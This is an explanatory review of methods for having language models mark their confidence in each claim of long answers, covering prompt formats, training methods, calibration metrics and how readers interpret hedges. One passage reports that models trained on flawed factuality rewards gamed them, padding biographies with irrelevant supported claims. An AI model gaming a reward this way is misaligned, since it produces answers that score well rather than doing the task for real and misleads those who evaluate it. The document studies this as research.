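# Verbalized and trained confidence in each claim of a language model's long answers

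## What does it mean to state confidence claim by claim?

A language model's long answers usually mix true statements with false ones, all in the same assured tone. A model that states its confidence claim by claim marks, within the answer, how likely each statement is to be true. A reader can then rely on some parts and look up others. Researchers have tried to get models to do this by prompting them, by training them on text that already contains expressions of doubt, and by reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce outputs that earn a higher score.

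Suppose a user asks for a short biography of Lise Meitner, and a model writes:

> Lise Meitner was a physicist, born in Vienna in 1878. She worked in Berlin with the chemist Otto Hahn and left Germany in 1938. She shared the 1944 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Hahn, and she died in Stockholm in 1968.

Six of the eight statements here are true. Two are false: Hahn received the prize alone, and Meitner died in Cambridge, England. Nothing in the wording sets those two apart. With a confidence on each statement, the same text might read:

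> Lise Meitner was a physicist (99%), born in Vienna (95%) in 1878 (90%). She worked in Berlin with the chemist Otto Hahn (95%) and left Germany in 1938 (85%). She shared the 1944 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Hahn (40%), and she died in Stockholm (30%) in 1968 (80%).

The errors remain, but a reader now knows where to look first.

### Claims and hedges

A claim is a statement in an answer that gives one piece of information and can be checked on its own. Verbalized confidence is confidence that the model writes in its output, as a number or in words. Other methods compute confidence without having the model write it, for instance from the probabilities the model assigns to its words, or from how often the same claim appears when the model answers the same question many times.

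A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a claim, such as "possibly" or "I am not sure". *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) gives an example answer that makes two claims about Barack Obama. It states without a hedge that he is an American politician, then hedges his birth year, 1961, with "I think" before it and "I'm not sure" after it. The paper measures faithful calibration, which compares each hedge with the model's own certainty, whereas factual calibration compares it with the truth.

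Both numbers and hedges can express a model's confidence in a claim. In *LOVEC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) prefer a number after each sentence, because a program can read it and filter by it, and because it leaves the sentence unchanged. Hedges read more naturally in prose but have no fixed value.

Some methods give one confidence to a whole sentence. The last sentence of the Meitner biography contains two false claims and a true one, so no single number suits all three. In *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) broke biographies by ChatGPT into separate facts. They counted 4.4 facts per sentence on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed facts that Wikipedia supported with facts that it did not. Zhang and colleagues still use whole sentences because this avoids the step of splitting them and gives output that people find easier to read, but it probably loses some precision.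 In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) compared the two units across several models and datasets. They found that claim-level scores generally did better, though they computed their scores from repeated samples and did not ask the model to write them.

### How claims are extracted and checked

To check whether stated confidence is accurate, researchers need to know which claims are true, and long answers contain too many claims for people to check by hand. Usually, a language model splits the answer into claims and rewrites each to make sense on its own, replacing pronouns with names. A program then searches Wikipedia or the web for evidence, and another model labels each claim according to whether the evidence supports it. Min and colleagues, who established this procedure, describe facts as supported by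 a given source and leave aside whether they are true in an absolute sense.

It is not always clear how to split an answer into claims. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban". This sentence divides into one claim for each state, but one could also extract "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". There is no natural stopping point, and an answer padded with claims like the last one would look very accurate. Splitting can also remove context. For example, a remark in favour of regulation, made in a podcast about electric vehicles, can become a general claim about the speaker's politics, which a checker may then reject based on evidence about another industry.

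Newer extractors deal with part of this. *VERISCORE* (2024) keeps only verifiable claims, each describing a single event or state with the details needed to identify it, and skips advice, fiction and opinion. Metropolitansky and Larson's own tool, Claimify, first removes unverifiable content, then looks for ambiguous wording and drops any sentence that the context does not clarify. It then splits the remaining sentences into claims.

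*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, October 2026) tested how far VERISCORE's labels can be trusted by having two people label 300 claims without seeing its verdicts. VERISCORE matched their consensus on 84% of the claims, which is respectable given that the two people agreed with each other on only 78%. It was less reliable when it rejected a claim. Where both people agreed, it was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so many of the claims it labels "false" are true claims for which the search found no support. The choice of source matters even more. Checking biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results lowered the share of supported claims by about twenty points.

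A model that gave perfectly accurate probabilities would look overconfident if a checker rejected true claims. Small differences between two methods mean little unless the same checker labeled the claims for both, using the same source.

### Measuring calibration

Factual calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches the share of its claims that are true. For example, about 70% of the claims given 70% confidence should be true. Researchers commonly measure calibration, or something close to it, in the following ways.

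Expected calibration error (ECE) puts claims with similar confidence into groups. In each group one takes the gap between the average confidence and the share of true claims, and then averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (size of group ÷ number of claims) × |share true − average confidence|

The Brier score does not require grouping claims. It is the average, over all claims, of the squared difference between the stated confidence and the truth (1 if the claim is true, 0 if false). Lower is better for both ECE and the Brier score.

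AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on how confidence ranks the claims. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim has higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 means every true claim ranks above every false one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Two hypothetical models each make ten claims, six of them true. Model A states 60% confidence in every claim. Model B states 90% confidence in five claims, all of them true, and 30% in the other five, one of which is true.

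Model A's claims form a single group with a confidence of 0.6, and 60% of them are true, so the ECE is 0. Its Brier score is (6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²) ÷ 10 = 0.24. The AUROC is 0.5 because all true and false claims have the same confidence.

Model B gives five claims a confidence of 0.9, and all five are true. It gives the other five a confidence of 0.3, and one of them is true, a share of 0.2. Confidence differs from the share of true claims by 0.1 in both groups, so the ECE is 0.1. The Brier score is (5 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.7² + 4 × 0.3²) ÷ 10 = 0.09. For AUROC, there are 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of a true and a false claim. The true claim has the higher confidence in 20 pairs and ties in the other 4. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (20 + 2) ÷ 24, or about 0.92.

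| | ECE (lower is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: 60% on everything | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| Model B: 90% on five claims, 30% on five | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.92 |

Model A has a perfect ECE but is useless, because it gives a reader no reason to doubt one claim more than another. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about yes-or-no questions, where a system that guesses at random and always reports 50% confidence has a perfect ECE.

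The Brier score differs between the two models because it is the sum of two terms. The first is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy within each group, which comes to 0 for Model A and 0.01 for Model B. The second is the uncertainty left inside the groups, calculated as the share of true claims multiplied by the share of false ones, which comes to 0.24 for Model A and 0.08 for Model B. Model B's error is easy to fix. If it wrote 100% instead of 90% and 20% instead of 30%, its ECE would be 0 and its Brier score 0.08. Relabelling would not help Model A, because it has not separated its claims into groups that differ in accuracy.

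AUROC is also incomplete, because it depends only on the order of the confidence scores. If Model B wrote 20% and 10% instead of 90% and 30%, its AUROC would stay the same, but a reader would throw away five true claims. A study that reports only one of these figures therefore leaves room for doubt.

### The training methods in outline

When a measure of confidence becomes a training target, it also matters whether the measure is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their real probability. The Brier score and the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer are both proper scoring rules. ECE is not, as the success of Model A suggests.

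Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) further trains a model to imitate example answers by raising the probability of each successive word in them. Teaching a model to state its confidence this way requires examples that already include confidence statements. Zhang and colleagues object that a model learns little from bad examples under SFT, and that SFT cannot penalize a confident error more than a doubtful one.

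Preference tuning trains a language model on judgements of which of two answers is better. In its classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model learns to predict these judgements, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model rates highly. Widely used chat assistants have been trained with some form of preference tuning, and Tian and colleagues found that it generally worsened the calibration of the internal probabilities of Llama-70B, an open model from Meta.

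Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one while limiting how far the model moves from a frozen copy of itself. Researchers usually collect the pairs before training starts, so the pairs may resemble the model's current answers less and less as training goes on.

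In proximal policy optimization (PPO), the model writes new answers throughout training. A reward function scores each answer, and the algorithm makes small updates that raise the probability of answers that score better than expected. A second network usually predicts the expected score.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) adapts PPO to work without this second network. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group average.

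The choice among these algorithms may not matter much. Amatya and colleagues trained one small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with five published methods for making answers more factual. The methods used PPO, GRPO, DPO and close variants. Those that sampled fresh answers performed about as well as those that learned from stored ones, and none improved substantially on the original model. Amatya and colleagues blame the rewards, which favoured length, format or brevity over accuracy. One reward counted any supported claim as a success, even if it was irrelevant to the question, and 36% of the biographies from the model trained on it contained such irrelevant claims. Each method was run only once, and the methods trained models to be accurate, not to state confidence. Still, there is no obvious reason why a reward for confidence would be harder to game.

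### Origins in short answers

The idea of matching a model's words to its accuracy began with research on chatbots answering trivia questions. In *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*, Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020) call a system linguistically calibrated if the confidence its wording expresses matches the likelihood that its reply is right. They asked BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot, trivia questions and had people label the replies. BlenderBot answered about 5% of the questions correctly but nearly 30% confidently. The researchers then trained a small network to predict from BlenderBot's internal states whether a reply was correct, and a second version of the chatbot to rephrase the reply with the appropriate degree of doubt.

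Among confident replies, the share of correct ones rose from 13.7% to 38.9%, but the system achieved this gain by almost never sounding confident. Of 3,793 test replies, 1,062 were confident before the change and 72 after it, and the number that were both confident and correct fell from about 145 to 28. ECE also depended heavily on how the researchers grouped the predictions. The same network had an ECE of 0.018 with twenty groups and 0.202 with two, because they used the midpoint of each group's range as its confidence, and the midpoint of a wide range is a poor estimate of the predictions inside it.

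Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, had the model write its own confidence instead of using a separate predictor. They fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model, on about 10,000 addition and subtraction questions, each followed by GPT-3's answer and a percentage. The percentage was GPT-3's actual accuracy on questions of that type, so an easy sum could be given a low percentage if most others of its type were hard. They then tested whether the skill carried over to different kinds of arithmetic.

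On questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, the written confidence had a Brier score of 0.220 (lower is better), against 0.374 for the probability that GPT-3 assigned to its answer and 0.341 for a constant guess. On multiplication and division, the constant guess scored about the same as the written confidence (0.153 against 0.155) and had less than half the calibration error. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the small change in difficulty between those questions and the training set, which favors a constant guess. They say reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule would have been more principled, but they chose supervised fine-tuning because it was easier to implement.

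Tian and colleagues also did without training. They asked ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and a Llama chat model to answer factual questions and give a probability that each answer was correct. With ChatGPT on trivia questions, the ECE was 0.140 when they estimated confidence from how often the same answer recurred in ten samples, and 0.068 when they asked for a probability. It fell to 0.050 when ChatGPT had to offer two guesses with a probability for each. On questions that play on popular misconceptions, the improvement was proportionally much smaller, from 0.451 to 0.389 with a single guess, and an error that large makes the stated probabilities nearly useless. These models are old, and the results mainly established that asking for a probability was worth trying.

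### Why one score does not serve a long text

In all of this early work, each short answer gets one confidence score. Band, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* that methods built for classification or short outputs cannot calibrate the many claims in a long output. It is also not obvious what a single score for a long answer would mean.

A single confidence score for a long answer could mean the probability that everything in the answer is true. The ChatGPT biographies in Min and colleagues' data held 34.7 facts on average. If each fact had a 95% chance of being true and errors were independent, a biography with 35 facts would have about a one in six chance of being entirely true. Nearly every long answer would then deserve a low score, including very good ones.

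The score could also stand for the share of claims that are true. The Meitner biography would then correctly get 75%, but the reader would still believe the false claim about a shared Nobel Prize. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) measures how much error can be missed this way. It compares calibration for whole responses, where the target is the share of true claims, with calibration for single claims, which are either true or false, on seven open models. For biographies by Mistral-7B-Instruct, with confidence taken from the probability that the model gives to "True" when asked about a claim in its context, the ECE was 0.083 for whole responses and 0.248 for single claims. Errors were generally larger at the claim level across the study's datasets and methods. This is to be expected, because too much confidence in one claim and too little in another can cancel out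 over a whole answer.

Accuracy also varies systematically within an answer. Min and colleagues found that claims near the end of a biography were wrong significantly more often than claims near the beginning. They suggest that models tend to open with what the training data repeats most, such as nationality and profession, and that early mistakes lead to later ones. A single confidence score for the whole answer doesn't show which parts are more likely to be wrong.

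Developers have begun to count errors by claim too. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 12.7% of the older model o3's claims are wrong, and 22.0% of its responses contain at least one major incorrect claim. For gpt-5-thinking, which OpenAI has also since replaced, the figures are 4.5% and 4.8%. These rates describe a model's average performance, so they don't help a reader find the wrong claim in a particular answer.

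Methods that compute a confidence for each claim, rather than having the model state it, take a lot of computation. Many of them generate extra answers to compare, use another model to extract the claims, or do both. A model that writes its confidence as it answers needs only one pass, and Zhang and colleagues report that their trained version runs about twenty times faster than methods based on repeated sampling.

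## How can a model be prompted to mark its confidence in each claim?

The simplest way to get a confidence level for each claim is to ask for it in the prompt. This requires no training and works with models that users can reach only through a chat window or an API. The prompt can specify which unit of text gets a confidence level, what scale to use, and whether the model states its confidence as it writes or afterwards. Common prompt formats differ in how many of these choices they leave to the model.

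| Format | Unit | Scale | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| General instruction to hedge | Model's choice | Words, model's choice | While writing |
| Examples with hedges | Suggested by the examples | Words suggested by the examples | While writing |
| Paired examples with and without hedges | Suggested by the examples | Words suggested by the examples | While writing |
| Draft, then revision | Model's choice | Words, model's choice | After a full draft |
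| Number after each sentence | Sentence | Usually 0 to 10 | Right after each sentence |
| List of claims with probabilities | Claim | 0 to 1 | Right after each claim |
| Second pass over a fixed text | Usually the sentence | Usually 0 to 10 | After the text is final |

### Asking for hedges

A general instruction leaves nearly everything to the model. Given the prompt "Write a short biography of Lise Meitner, and say so if you are unsure about anything", a model might produce:

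> Lise Meitner was a physicist, born in Vienna in 1878. She worked in Berlin with the chemist Otto Hahn and left Germany in 1938. She shared the 1944 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Hahn. I do not have detailed information about her later life.

The false claim about the Nobel Prize remains, and the hedge is too vague to warn the reader about any particular date or place. In *LoGU*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that prompted models often hedged like this, for instance by writing that they had no detailed information about a person's early life.

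Few-shot prompting adds worked examples to the instruction. One example might be a biography of Emmy Noether that reads "Noether was a mathematician, born in Erlangen. I am not sure in which year she moved to the United States." The model might then write:

> Lise Meitner was a physicist, born in Vienna in 1878. She worked in Berlin with the chemist Otto Hahn and left Germany in 1938. She shared the 1944 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Hahn and died in Stockholm, but I am not sure in which year.

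The hedge is now specific, but the model has applied it to something it had right in the original passage. The model copied the form of the example, a doubtful year.

Paired examples show a good and a bad answer to each question, so that the model can see the difference. The bad answer about Noether might state flatly that she moved to the United States in 1931 (it was 1933). A possible result is:

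> Lise Meitner was a physicist, born in Vienna. She worked in Berlin with the chemist Otto Hahn. I am not sure whether she won a Nobel Prize.

This removes both errors, but also the correct years of Meitner's birth, departure and death. Examples in the prompt can encourage such omissions. One pair in Yang and colleagues' prompt is about a Kenyan health website, and its good answer is shorter than the bad one but contains no hedges.

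In the draft-and-revision format, the model first answers normally. A second prompt then tells it to "rewrite the answer so that it shows where you are unsure, and leave the rest as it is". Starting from the original Meitner passage, the revision might read:

> Lise Meitner was a physicist, born in Vienna. She worked in Berlin with the chemist Otto Hahn, and they shared the 1944 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

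Here too the model deleted details instead of hedging them, and it left an error undetected. Yang and colleagues' own sample revision, about a Mexican drug lord, omits the date and place of birth and contains no hedges.

Yang and colleagues compared these four prompts on biographies by Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta. Factual accuracy is the share of unhedged claims that are true. For uncertain accuracy, they turned each hedged claim into a short question and counted the hedge as accurate if the model got the question wrong. Vague hedges did not count as accurate. The last column of the table can be calculated from the factual accuracy and the number of false claims.

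| Prompt (Llama 3 8B, biographies) | Factual accuracy | Uncertain accuracy | Unhedged false claims per answer | Unhedged true claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No request for hedges | 51.9% | – | 20.4 | 22.0 |
| General instruction | 53.8% | 65.4% | 14.9 | 17.4 |
| Few-shot examples | 58.7% | 69.1% | 11.7 | 16.6 |
| Paired examples | 60.6% | 46.3% | 9.9 | 15.2 |
| Draft, then revision | 51.8% | 40.5% | 18.8 | 20.2 |

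All four prompts reduced the number of true claims as well as false ones. The general instruction cut false claims by 27% and true claims by 21%, so accuracy hardly changed. Paired examples cut false claims by about half and true claims by nearly a third. The model presumably hedged some of the missing true claims and left out others.

Paired examples had the highest factual accuracy, but their hedges were poorly placed. In the biographies written without a request for hedges, 48.1% of the claims were false, so a model that hedged at random would have an uncertain accuracy of very roughly 48%. This assumes that short questions are about as hard as the claims in a biography. Paired examples and self-revision did no better than random hedging would. Few-shot examples look like the best choice in this table, since they gave most of the gain in accuracy and the best-placed hedges.

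That ranking does not hold for the other model in the study, Mistral 7B. The general instruction raised its factual accuracy on biographies the most, from 38.8% without a request for hedges to 43.6%. Its accuracy was 41.7% with few-shot examples, 40.3% with paired examples and 38.3% with self-revision. The general instruction also gave both models their highest accuracy of the four prompts on LongFact, a set of questions about 38 topics. Examples evidently help some models with some subjects, and it is hard to predict which. Yang and colleagues also trained both models to hedge, and the fully trained versions were more accurate than any of the prompted ones on all three datasets.

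### Asking for numbers

A number after each sentence fixes the unit, the scale and the timing. With the instruction "After each sentence, add a score from 0 to 10 for how sure you are that it is true", the Meitner passage might come out as:

> Lise Meitner was a physicist, born in Vienna in 1878. (10) She worked in Berlin with the chemist Otto Hahn and left Germany in 1938. (9) She shared the 1944 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Hahn, and she died in Stockholm in 1968. (8)

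Zhang and colleagues call this free-form tagging, because the model chooses both the text and the scores. The last sentence again puts true and false claims under one high score. A more basic problem is that the small models in their study, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, often failed to follow the format. Both needed fine-tuning on correctly formatted answers before the main training could start.

A structured list makes the claim the unit. The prompt "Give five separate facts about Lise Meitner, each with the probability that it is true" might produce:

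> 1. Lise Meitner was a physicist. (0.99)
> 2. She was born in Vienna. (0.97)
> 3. She worked in Berlin with Otto Hahn. (0.96)
> 4. She left Germany in 1938. (0.93)
> 5. She shared the 1944 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. (0.85)

There are no mixed sentences, and a program can read the list without another model to extract the claims, but the answer is no longer ordinary prose. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) builds on the same format, with a confidence between 0 and 1 for every claim, but trains the model to use it.

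*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested such a list without training. DeepSeek Flash wrote five claims about each of 20 people and gave a confidence for each claim. Claude Sonnet 5 checked the claims against Wikipedia without seeing the confidences. After hand corrections to its verdicts, Wikipedia supported 83 of the 100 claims, contradicted 5 and did not settle 12. Mean confidence was 0.919 for the supported claims and 0.830 for the contradicted ones, with an AUROC of 0.884.

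The ranking is promising, but the average confidence in false claims was 83%, which would mislead anyone who took the numbers literally. Both figures are imprecise because there were only five false claims. The format may also have made the task easier, because a model asked for only five facts can pick the best-known ones. As with VERISCORE, the checker wrongly rejected many claims. Claude Sonnet 5 marked 20 as contradicted, and the researchers overturned 15 of those verdicts.

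The remaining format scores a text that already exists, which is useful when nobody may change the wording or when researchers want to compare several models on the same sentences. In Zhang and colleagues' version, iterative tagging, a program shows the model one sentence at a time, along with the question, the earlier sentences and the scores they received. For the last sentence of the Meitner biography, the model would see something like this and replace the question mark with a number:

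> Lise Meitner was a physicist, born in Vienna in 1878. (10) She worked in Berlin with the chemist Otto Hahn and left Germany in 1938. (9) She shared the 1944 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Hahn, and she died in Stockholm in 1968. (?)

Zhang and colleagues' trained models did worse when the earlier scores were hidden, even though those scores might bias the later ones. They suggest that an earlier score serves as a reference point and helps the model judge only the current sentence. Another possible reason is that the models had learned from texts with a score after every sentence, so a text without scores was unfamiliar.

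Zhang and colleagues also tested a simpler prompt that gave an untrained model a whole paragraph and asked it to score one sentence from 0 to 10. They compared these scores with GPT-4o's ratings of how factual each sentence was, using Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree (here, 100 means the same order and 0 means no relation). On WildHallucinations, a set of topics taken from real conversations with chatbots, the correlation was only 13.4 for Llama 3 8B and 35.1 for Gemma 2 9B. Checking each sentence against ten other samples from the same model gave higher correlations, 47.8 for Llama and 43.2 for Gemma. The small models' answers therefore contained more information about their reliability than the scores did.

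Untrained Llama 3 8B did even worse with iterative tagging, with a correlation of 9.1. But its Brier score was 0.108, much better than the 0.203 from the plainer prompt. It probably gave most sentences a similar score, close to the text's average factuality, much as Model A gave everything 60%.

### Timing, wording and scale

Meyer and colleagues' main experiment used short answers, but it is relevant to whether a separate call for confidence is worthwhile. They had two models answer 99 trivia questions and state their confidence in the same response, then asked separately for the probability that each answer was true. DeepSeek Flash did much better when it gave its confidence with the answer, with a Brier score of 0.042 against 0.132 for the separate call. In the separate call, its average confidence was 78%, although 91% of its answers were right. For Claude Sonnet 5 the difference was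 small, and confidence from the separate call ranked the answers slightly better. Each model made fewer than ten errors, which is too few to recommend either timing in general.

Small changes in a prompt's wording also affect the confidence a model reports. Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and changed the request for confidence, once by paraphrasing it and once by asking for the probability that the answer was wrong. Scores moved by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, and 4% to 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. A program that hides every claim scored below 0.8 would therefore show a somewhat different text after a small edit to its prompt.

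A model can express its confidence in words or divide it among several answers instead of giving a single number. A second-pass prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers ten phrases, from "No chance" for probabilities below 0.1 to "Almost certain" for those above 0.9. Each phrase has a fixed meaning, so a program can read it as easily as a number. *BAS* (2026) includes a prompt that asks for several possible answers with probabilities that add up to 1. For Meitner's place of death, a model might give Stockholm 0.5, Cambridge 0.4 and London 0.1, and the rival answers would make it harder to justify a high score for Stockholm. Both prompts are for questions with a single answer, though, and a biography with 35 claims would need 35 separate lists of phrases or answers.

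### Metacognitive prompting

In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) tried to improve hedging with prompts that describe the model as good at metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. They aimed for faithful calibration, in which hedges match the model's own certainty, or intrinsic confidence.

They did not write the final prompts by hand. A "master prompt" told GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write ten system prompts, which are standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question. The master prompt included one of three strategies:

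- The model should reflect on its confidence before it answers.
- The model has "high metacognitive sensitivity", meaning that it can accurately detect how sure it is, and should express this in its answer.
- The model has the same ability, and also gets a list of phrases with probabilities, such as "almost certain" for 0.92, "probably" for 0.69 and "unlikely" for 0.21.

This produced 20 prompts for each strategy. Liu and colleagues added these prompts to a plain instruction to hedge when uncertain. They tested the third strategy, which had looked best in early trials, on 14 models and ten datasets.

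To score an answer, Liu and colleagues had another model rate how decisively each claim was worded, from 0 to 1. They compared this rating with the claim's intrinsic confidence, estimated from its agreement with 20 more samples. The score is 1 minus the average gap, with every level of intrinsic confidence weighted equally. A model that never hedges gets about 0.5, because its decisiveness is always 1 while the confidence levels average 0.5.

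Without a request for hedges, most models scored around 0.5 or lower. Metacognitive prompts raised the average score across datasets by up to 0.30 compared with no request, and by up to 0.24 compared with the plain instruction. On PopQA, a set of questions about people and works that are often obscure, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.57 with the plain instruction and 0.75 with a metacognitive prompt. Three graduate students compared 120 pairs of response sets and preferred the metacognitive version in 83% of the cases with a clear winner.

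It is less clear that metacognition explains the gain. When Liu and colleagues removed all mention of it from the third strategy, leaving only the list of phrases, GPT-4o-mini still reached 0.68 to 0.69. Across the four models in this test, the list alone achieved between about half and four fifths of the gain, and the description of metacognition alone achieved about as much or more. Combining the two therefore adds less than might be expected. The list may also have an advantage in the scoring, since its probabilities come from a survey that Liu and colleagues also used to select and validate the model that rates decisiveness.

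Liu and colleagues report that the prompts largely preserved accuracy relative to the plain instruction. This comparison doesn't measure any accuracy lost from having to hedge in the first place. The tests also covered only short tasks, such as factual questions and school mathematics, with answers of at most 250 tokens (words or pieces of words). Results could differ for long biographies, where a model has to decide repeatedly whether to hedge.

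In the same study, the other formats helped some models on short factual questions. Few-shot examples raised the score for four of five models by 0.04 to 0.06 and lowered it for Llama 3.1 8B. Drafting and then revising helped Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o-mini but none of the three open models. Yang and colleagues also found that self-revision worked poorly on small models. These results suggest that revision helps only when a model is good enough at spotting its own doubtful claims.

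### Reasoning before scoring

A model can also write out its reasoning before it gives a confidence. Podolak and Verma (*Read Your Own Mind*, 2025) tested this on 270 short questions with a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason step by step. They controlled the length of the reasoning by cutting it off at a fixed point, or by adding the word "Wait" whenever the model would have stopped early.

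With no reasoning, the stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than chance. With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, the AUROC rose to 0.80 and accuracy rose from 41% to 63%. Most of the gain in accuracy came from mathematics. On factual questions, which are closer to the claims in a biography, about 220 tokens of reasoning raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84 but hardly changed accuracy (51% to 53%). Sampling ten answers and measuring how much they disagreed gave an AUROC of 0.89 with a similar amount of computation. Even with reasoning, the model remained overconfident, since its average confidence in wrong answers fell only to about 80%.

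Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has no hidden sense of its own certainty to report, and has to create one by writing down alternatives. As evidence, they show that GPT-4o-mini, when given the model's reasoning, could identify wrong answers about as well as the model's own confidence did. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) present evidence against this conclusion in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*. By altering and blocking parts of a model's internal activity, they showed that a confidence signal forms while the model answers, and that the model retrieves it later when it states a number. This signal also contains more than the probabilities of the words in the answer. Both findings can be true if the signal is weak, or if some models express it badly without extra text.

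Reasoning helped on short answers, in a single model. Reasoning about each claim in a long answer would take many tokens. A biography might be 400 tokens long, but if it made 35 claims and each needed 220 tokens of reasoning, the reasoning would total about 7,700 tokens. One round of reasoning for the whole answer would use fewer tokens, but it might examine only a few of the claims.

### Choosing a format

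If the answer does not have to be prose, a list of single claims with probabilities is probably the best format to try first. It avoids sentences that mix true and false claims, and in the only test without training, which was tiny, the probabilities ranked the claims well. For ordinary prose, a score after each sentence is suitable if a program will filter the text, but hedges are better for a human reader. A prompt for hedges should request specific phrases and give each one a fixed value. Marking confidence in a second pass makes most sense when the text must stay unchanged.

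In any of these formats, using the confidence to decide which claims to check first is safer than treating it as a probability. Prompted scores from small models of the Llama 3 8B generation are too weak even for that. With newer models, it is worth checking a sample of claims from the intended subject before choosing a threshold, and again whenever the model or the prompt changes.

No published study seems to have compared all of these formats on the same long texts with the same model. Yang and colleagues compared ways of asking for hedges but did not ask for numbers. Zhang and colleagues compared numerical scores but left out methods that hedge in words, because these are hard to evaluate automatically. So it is unknown whether "probably" separates true claims from false ones better or worse than "70%", or whether a list of claims works better than scores for sentences when the same checker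 judges both. No one seems to have tested metacognitive prompts, or prompted reasoning before each score, on answers with dozens of claims either. Some of these experiments would take little work. For instance, a current model could mark the same claims with both numbers and hedges in a set of biographies that people have already checked.

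## What probability does a hedge convey to a reader?

A number such as 70% can go straight into the formula for ECE or the Brier score, but someone must first assign a probability to a word like "probably". Suppose a model marks 100 claims as "likely" and 65 of them are true. If "likely" means 65%, the model is perfectly calibrated. If it means 80%, the model is overconfident by 15 points, and if it means 50%, it is underconfident by 15 points. Measuring faithful calibration also requires assigning a probability to each hedge, because the model's own certainty is a number.

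### Assigning numbers to phrases

The simplest mapping assigns a range of probabilities to each phrase in a list. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) used nine such phrases to write hedged training examples, in a method they call Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. The table shows six of the nine next to the alternatives they tried later.

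| Model's confidence | Hedge | Alternative hedge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | impossible | highly improbable |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | unlikely | doubtful |
| 0.4 to 0.55 | possible | maybe |
| 0.55 to 0.7 | likely | reasonably possible |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | very likely | highly probable |
| 0.9 to 1 | certain | definite |

The ranges draw on *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities* (Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2022), a meta-analysis that pooled results from 21 articles, dated 1967 to 2018, in which people translated phrases into percentages. One of these, Budescu and Wallsten's often-cited *Consistency in interpretation of probabilistic phrases* (1985), surveyed 32 psychology students. The pooled averages for the 35 phrases ranged from 7% for "impossible" to 95% for "definite", with "perhaps" at 50%.

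Individual readings varied widely around these averages. In one study, readings of "likely" ranged from 50% to 95%. For 29 of the 35 phrases, the averages also differed between studies by more than chance would explain. Context may be part of the reason, since some studies asked about medicine and others about gambling or job offers. Most participants were students, and only one study asked patients.

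Individual readers tend to be consistent in how they interpret hedges, and different readers agree more about the order of phrases than about the probabilities they convey. Vogel and colleagues describe a study in which British, Greek and Malaysian participants ranked 23 phrases in much the same order but gave them considerably different probabilities. AUROC is therefore a safer measure for hedged text than ECE or the Brier score, because it depends only on order.

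A mapping can also be right on average and still produce misleading sentences. When asked who directed the film *Two of Us*, one of Eikema and colleagues' trained models answered, "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed Two of Us". Under the mapping, this is a guess with 10% to 20% confidence, but a reader would surely take it as a denial. The model used "impossible" or "almost impossible" in 54% of its answers to questions about people and works that were often obscure.

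Teigen argues that verbal probabilities like these carry "surplus" meanings beyond the probability itself. These meanings arise from what a phrase implies in conversation, whether or not the speaker intends it. "There is a small chance that she died in Stockholm" and "it is unlikely that she died in Stockholm" could stand for the same probability, but the first presents Stockholm as a possibility, while the second casts doubt on it.

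Eikema and colleagues found that their method worked about as well with the alternative hedges, with a faithfulness score of 0.80 against 0.78 (1 is perfect). But they also gave the model that judged the hedges new examples that matched the alternative set. So the test shows that a model can learn either set of phrases, but it doesn't show that people read both sets the same way.

### Scoring hedges in free text

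Models often write phrases that aren't on any list, such as "if memory serves". Researchers have usually asked another language model to rate how sure a sentence sounds. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, point out that earlier work, including the 2024 paper that introduced the Obama example, had validated these model raters on only 18 phrases. They set out to collect human ratings of much more varied wording.

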